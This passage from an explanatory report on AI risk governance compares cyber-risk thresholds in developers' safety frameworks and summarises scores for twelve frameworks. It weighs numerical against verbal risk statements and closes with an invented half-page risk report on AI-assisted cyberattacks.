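Jackson and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds from developers' safety frameworks. The table shows some of these thresholds, all from framework versions published by the end of 2025.

| Developer | Key wording of the threshold | Compared with what? | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Existing bottlenecks | Not stated |
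| OpenAI, "Critical" | "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Nothing | Not stated |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Not specified | "Destructive" |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not specified | "Severe scale" |
| Amazon | "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" | Public research and tools | Not stated |
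| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift to a low- to medium-skilled actor's ability" | Not specified | "Highly disruptive or destructive" |

A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI's "Critical" wording adds that the model must develop such exploits without human help in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish, given only a general goal.

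None of these thresholds contains a probability, a range or a tail measure. Google DeepMind's comes closest to a risk estimate because it refers to expected harm, but it does not specify how much harm counts as severe. Meta instead bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud or automated attacks on well-defended networks. This connects them to scenarios, but an outcome alone does not include a probability.

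Whether a model reaches these thresholds depends mostly on how people interpret the adjectives. Suppose AI raises the attackers' success rate from 1% to 2% in the invented example, which takes the expected loss from $10 million to $20 million. One developer might reasonably call this "meaningful" because the loss has doubled, while another might say that an extra $10 million is not "material" for a whole economy. A quantitative threshold could instead be a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack that costs over $1 billion. This would give people a shared definition, though they could still disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

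Risk can also rise gradually without any developer crossing a threshold if the "publicly available tools" they compare their models with include competitors' AI models. Suppose each new model raises expected losses by 15% over the best model already available, and every developer considers that too little to count. After ten releases, expected losses are about four times as high. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding risks from already public information only if people can get that information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

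### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers gave each developer a score, a supporting quote and suggestions on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

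The reviewers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any developer achieved on each criterion. For example, if one developer scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 60%, their totals are 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling is 70%. The peer ceiling for the 12 frameworks was 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
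| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Developers could improve their governance a lot by adopting each other's practices. In risk analysis, a developer that adopted every good practice in the industry would still be far from what the reviewers want, and further than in any other area. The reviewers suggest that risk analysis methods may still be under development, which fits the state of the risk models described earlier.

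All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. The reviewers want each developer to state a maximum probability and severity, then connect that limit to test results and safeguards. Suppose a developer tolerates an expected loss of $15 million a year. If its tests imply that attackers would cause $20 million in losses a year without safeguards, its safeguards must prevent at least a quarter of that loss. If they can't, the developer should pause. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards are strong enough.

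Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Many reserved the right to decide later by attaching phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like a pause. Seven of the 12 got no points for involving internal auditors, who could check whether the people producing a risk estimate had reasons to make it low.

These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The reviewers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they mainly checked whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They all worked at SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models, and they took their criteria largely from a framework led by one of them. A reviewer who doubts that AI risk can be quantified would probably give less weight to numerical tolerances, which might change the totals but wouldn't make "severe"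 easier to measure.

### Arguments for words and for numbers

The best reason not to publish a number is that the data are weak. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Jackson and colleagues note in their review of open problems that most research on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and offers few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios. Publishing "2.3%" would also raise the earlier objection about false precision, especially if journalists drop the caveats.

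However, a developer that replaces the number with "low" is still judging the probability, and one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 while another takes it to mean 1 in 10. A wide range conveys weak evidence better. If the developer's experts think the probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, publishing that range avoids false precision and shows readers the worrying upper end. Without it, readers can't distinguish a risk that is probably low from one that nobody understands.

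Developers can also publish bands, such as 0.1% to 1%. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that assigns risks to bands and records the assumptions and uncertainties behind each one. Bands are coarse, but readers can compare them between developers if everyone uses the same limits.

A more serious objection to publishing details is that criminals could learn from a step-by-step model of an attack or an account of how a safeguard fails. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

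The risk of helping criminals is a good reason to keep attack methods secret, but it is rarely a reason to withhold the total loss, its range or the names of the broad factors. Criminals gain little from learning that damage per attack is more uncertain than the number of attempts. A developer can publish those results and give the sensitive parts to the regulator.

Ziosi and colleagues separate problems in AI risk management that lack scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. Estimating the risk of a one-in-a-million catastrophe belongs to the first group. Listing the assumptions behind an estimate seems closer to the second, since a developer can write down what it assumed without any new science.

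### A half-page risk report

The half-page report below covers the invented cyberattack example and uses the input ranges from the sensitivity analysis. The central values still multiply to $20 million, but the lopsided ranges for the success rate and the damage raise the average to $62 million.

To estimate the chance of a bad year, we combine this uncertainty with variation between attacks. As in an earlier example, one successful attack in 100 costs about 90 times the average. We list the attack on a software supplier separately because a single event of that size would be hard to see in the average.

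| Item | Estimate for the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Scope | One type of cyberattack, carried out with the help of one AI system |
| Inputs, with 90% ranges | 100 attackers (50 to 200); 10 attempts each (8 to 12); 2% succeed (1% to 6%); average damage of $1 million per success ($0.5 million to $5 million) |
| Evidence | Expert judgement, never checked against outcomes |
| Baseline | Without AI, half as many attempts succeed, so the expected loss is half as large |
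| Expected loss | $62 million on average, with a 90% range of $7 million to $193 million |
| If all inputs rise and fall together | The 90% range widens to between $2 million and $720 million |
| Main drivers | Knowing the damage per success would typically lower the top of the range from $193 million to $120 million; knowing the success rate would lower it to $148 million |
| If a more capable model appears | Twice as many attackers and a success rate half as high again would triple the expected loss |
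| Severe scenario | An attack through a software supplier costs $2.5 billion; experts give it a 1% chance; the expected loss above leaves it out |
| Chance of a bad year, including the severe scenario | About 20% for a total loss above $100 million; about 1.3% for one above $1 billion |
| Left out | Other types of attack, new defences and limits on who can use the AI |
| Next update | In six months, or as soon as tests suggest that more than 3% of attempts succeed |

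A reader can now challenge particular parts of the estimate. For instance, someone who thinks the supplier attack is ten times less likely can work out that the chance of losing more than $1 billion falls from 1.3% to about 0.4%, while the chance of losing more than $100 million hardly changes.
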